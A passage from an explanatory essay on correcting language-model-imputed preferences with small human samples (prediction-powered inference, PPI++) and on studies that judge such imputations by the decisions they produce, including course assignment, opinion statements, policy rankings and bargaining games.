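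A choice that survives these tests is safe against the kinds of errors found in the validation sample, but not against errors in people's own answers, such as overstated values, because the tests treat those answers as correct.

### Correcting an average with a small sample

When a decision affects a whole town, the researcher can't interview everyone, but she can interview a few people and use their answers to correct the model. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. For an average, it works like this:

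estimate = average imputed value for everyone + average of (own answer − imputed value) in the sample

Suppose a model imputes how much each of 10,000 residents values a garden, and the average is 62 out of 100. A researcher then asks 100 randomly chosen residents, and their answers average 8 points below the model's estimates for them. The corrected average is 62 − 8 = 54.

The correction works no matter how bad the model is, because a random sample lets us estimate the model's average error, up to chance variation. But the sample has to come from the same population as the other residents, and the model must not have been trained on the sample's answers. Without the correction, 10,000 imputed values can give a precise but wrong answer. According to *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023), treating predictions as real data leads to invalid conclusions, while the prediction-powered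 method gives valid confidence intervals.

#### What the predictions add

The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(variance of the gaps / sample size + variance of the imputed values / population size)

The gaps are the differences between people's own answers and the model's estimates. Suppose own answers have a standard deviation of 25, imputed values have one of 16, and the correlation between them is 0.2, much like the twins in the mega-study. The variance of the gaps is then 625 + 256 − 2 × 0.2 × 25 × 16 = 721, which is larger than the variance of the answers themselves (625). The margin of error is therefore about 5.3 points, against 4.9 for averaging the 100 answers alone. Using the model makes the estimate less precise, as if the researcher had asked only 86 people.

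Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this problem by giving the predictions a weight, λ:

estimate = average own answer in the sample + λ × (average imputed value for everyone − average imputed value in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the model. When the population is much larger than the sample, the best weight is the covariance between own answers and imputed values, divided by the variance of the imputed values. In the example that is 80 / 256, or about 0.31. The variance of the estimate then shrinks by the square of the correlation:

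variance = (variance of own answers / sample size) × (1 − correlation²)

At a correlation of 0.2, the last factor is 0.96, so 100 respondents plus the imputed utilities of 10,000 residents give about the same precision as 104 respondents alone (100 / 0.96).

| Correlation | Where it comes from | What 100 respondents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Digital twins in the mega-study | 104 |
| 0.64 | Simulations by Park and colleagues, on survey questions with ordered answers | 169 |
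| 0.78 | A perfect predictor of people's stable answers in Twin-2K-500 | 256 |

The second row assumes that the 0.64 describes differences between people on the same question. The last row shows that even a perfect model of stable preferences would not replace a survey, because the sample's own answers are noisy. The method helps most when predictions are very accurate. For example, when Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic estimated the share of spiral galaxies from over 1.3 million images, a good image classifier made the estimate far more precise than human labels alone did.

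#### Why a correct average is not enough for a bargain

The method corrects the average estimate but not errors that differ between residents. Subtracting 8 points from every resident's estimate leaves the difference between Ana's and Ben's unchanged, and if the model had swapped their utilities, the swap would not affect the average.

A rule that adds utilities needs only the average to be right, because the sum is the average multiplied by the number of people. Nash's rule multiplies people's gains, so it also depends on how utilities are distributed. In the previous section's example, a playground is worth 0.8 to 80% of a street's residents and 0.3 to the other 20%, and a model gives everyone the mean of 0.7. Suppose the alternative is a community hall worth 0.68 to everyone, and that having neither is worth 0. With the imputed utilities, the playground wins. With the true ones, the playground's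 gains have the same product as if everyone gained 0.8^0.8 × 0.3^0.2, or about 0.66, so the hall wins. Although the model's average is exactly right, using its utilities would leave a fifth of the residents with 0.3 instead of 0.68.

The researcher can avoid this problem by applying the correction to the logarithms of the gains instead of the gains themselves. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the option with the highest Nash product also has the highest average logarithm. In the example, the average logarithm is −0.36 for the imputed gains and −0.42 for the true ones, and the hall's −0.39 lies between them. However, gains near zero have extremely negative logarithms, so a few people with such gains can make the estimate very unstable, and a gain of zero has no logarithm. The method also needs human answers about every option, and a separate sample for each group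 if the errors differ between groups.

The correction also treats the human answer as the target. If residents overstate what they would pay for a garden, it moves the model's average to the overstated figure, even if the original average was closer to what they would really pay.

### Studies that judged the outcome

A few studies have tested imputed preferences by the outcomes they produce. These studies cover university courses, statements of opinion and policy proposals. None involves Nash bargains between people in conflict, but they show how accurate the preferences had to be for each decision.

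#### Choosing courses

Some business schools assign courses with software that asks students to value each course, and students often make mistakes in doing so. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let each student add a paragraph in their own words. A language model read the paragraph and judged which schedule the student would prefer in each of about 300 pairs. The system used those judgments to improve its estimate of the student's values.

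The courses that students received were worth 19.3% more to them than the ones they would have received from their original reports, and students did better in 74% of runs. In the same simulation, an earlier system that asked students 20 comparison questions improved the value by 14.2%. The estimated values explained only 22% of the variation in students' true values but still produced better schedules, which is the strongest evidence here that inaccurate estimates can lead to good decisions.

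The researchers also replaced the language model with a program that answered a chosen share of questions correctly and made random mistakes on the rest.

| Questions answered correctly | Value of the courses received (original reports = 100) | Runs in which the student did better |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 126.5 | 84.5% |
| 65% | 118.0 | 71.9% |
| 60% | 104.3 | 52.9% |
| 55% | 85.8 | 26.1% |

At 55% accuracy, students would have been better off without the extra answers. Soumalias and colleagues prove that any accuracy above 50% is enough for the true values to be among the best fits to the answers, but with a limited number of questions this did not guarantee a better outcome. The real language model answered about 72% of questions correctly but achieved 119.3, less than the program did at 70%. The uncertainty is large, but this may mean that a language model's mistakes follow patterns and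 do more harm than random ones.

The students in this study were simulated. A small language model wrote their paragraphs from utilities that the researchers had set, so the true values were known. Every course had unlimited seats, so students did not compete for places, and the study tested whether the system could find each student's favourite schedule. The gain depended on students making many mistakes in their original reports. When the researchers greatly reduced those mistakes, the gain fell to 3.9%, which was not significantly different from zero.

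#### Representing a population's opinions

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) first proves that its decision rule treats people fairly if a model's predictions are perfect, and then measures how close the predictions come to being perfect.

The rule picks a few statements to represent the opinions of a population. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The rule guarantees, for example, that there is no group of 20 or more people who all rated the same statement "excellently" but were each assigned a statement they rated lower. Stretching everyone's ratings by the same formula doesn't change the result, so the predictions only have to get the order of the ratings right. That includes the order between different people's ratings, so stretching only one person's ratings could change the result.

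The researchers therefore tested the order of ratings across people. They asked 100 Americans for their views on abortion policy, and GPT-4o predicted each person's rating of a statement from their written answers and their ratings of four other statements. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. When the differing ratings came from two people rating the same statement, it was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 50% for a predictor that gave everyone that statement's average rating. This is much better evidence than the mega-study's that a model can tell people apart, probably because the model had detailed answers on the same topic it was predicting.

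The researchers then showed the five chosen statements to a new sample of 100 Americans and matched each person to one of them. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is direct evidence about the outcome, but it comes from people whose opinions the model had never predicted. It also doesn't show how much the predictions contributed, because five broad statements chosen without them might have satisfied many people too. To test this, the same participants could rate a set chosen without the predictions.

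#### Ranking policy proposals

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of proposals from the 2022 presidential candidates' programmes. They trained six models on half of the participants and predicted the choices of the other half from details such as age, education and political orientation. Four of the models were right 69% to 77% of the time.

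They also measured each proposal's win rate, the share of comparisons it won. Win rates from a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained about 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding a model's predictions for other participants raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points. Like prediction-powered inference, this approach uses a small sample to estimate a population's average, but unlike that method, it doesn't correct the predictions for bias.

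That bias could matter because all six models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives, even when the researchers trained them on equal numbers of each. The added predictions might improve the overall ranking but be wrong about what conservatives want most. Some models also changed their answer in more than 30% of cases when the two proposals swapped places. Even if win rates are predicted with 75% accuracy, the wrong proposal can come first, so a check on the decision would compare the top few proposals with the ones the full group chose.

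#### Equal totals, different bargains

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied bargains in which the researchers knew the true utilities because they had assigned them. Groups of three people traded coloured chips, each with a private value to each player, and were paid their gains in dollars. Language models then played the same games among themselves. At the middle of three difficulty levels, the human groups achieved 59% of the highest possible total gain and GPT-4o groups achieved 62%.

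The two kinds of group had similar total gains, but people proposed trades that looked fairer and that other players rejected more often. GPT-4o made cautious offers that gave a lot to the other players, who usually accepted. A validation that compares only total gains would miss such differences, so it should also compare what each person receives.

A similar game could test imputed utilities. The researcher would assign values to the players, have a model interview them and estimate those values, and compare the Nash choice under the estimates with the choice under the assigned values. Because the players would know their values exactly, the test would measure how much the interview and the model distort a clear preference. It would show much less about preferences that people have not yet worked out.
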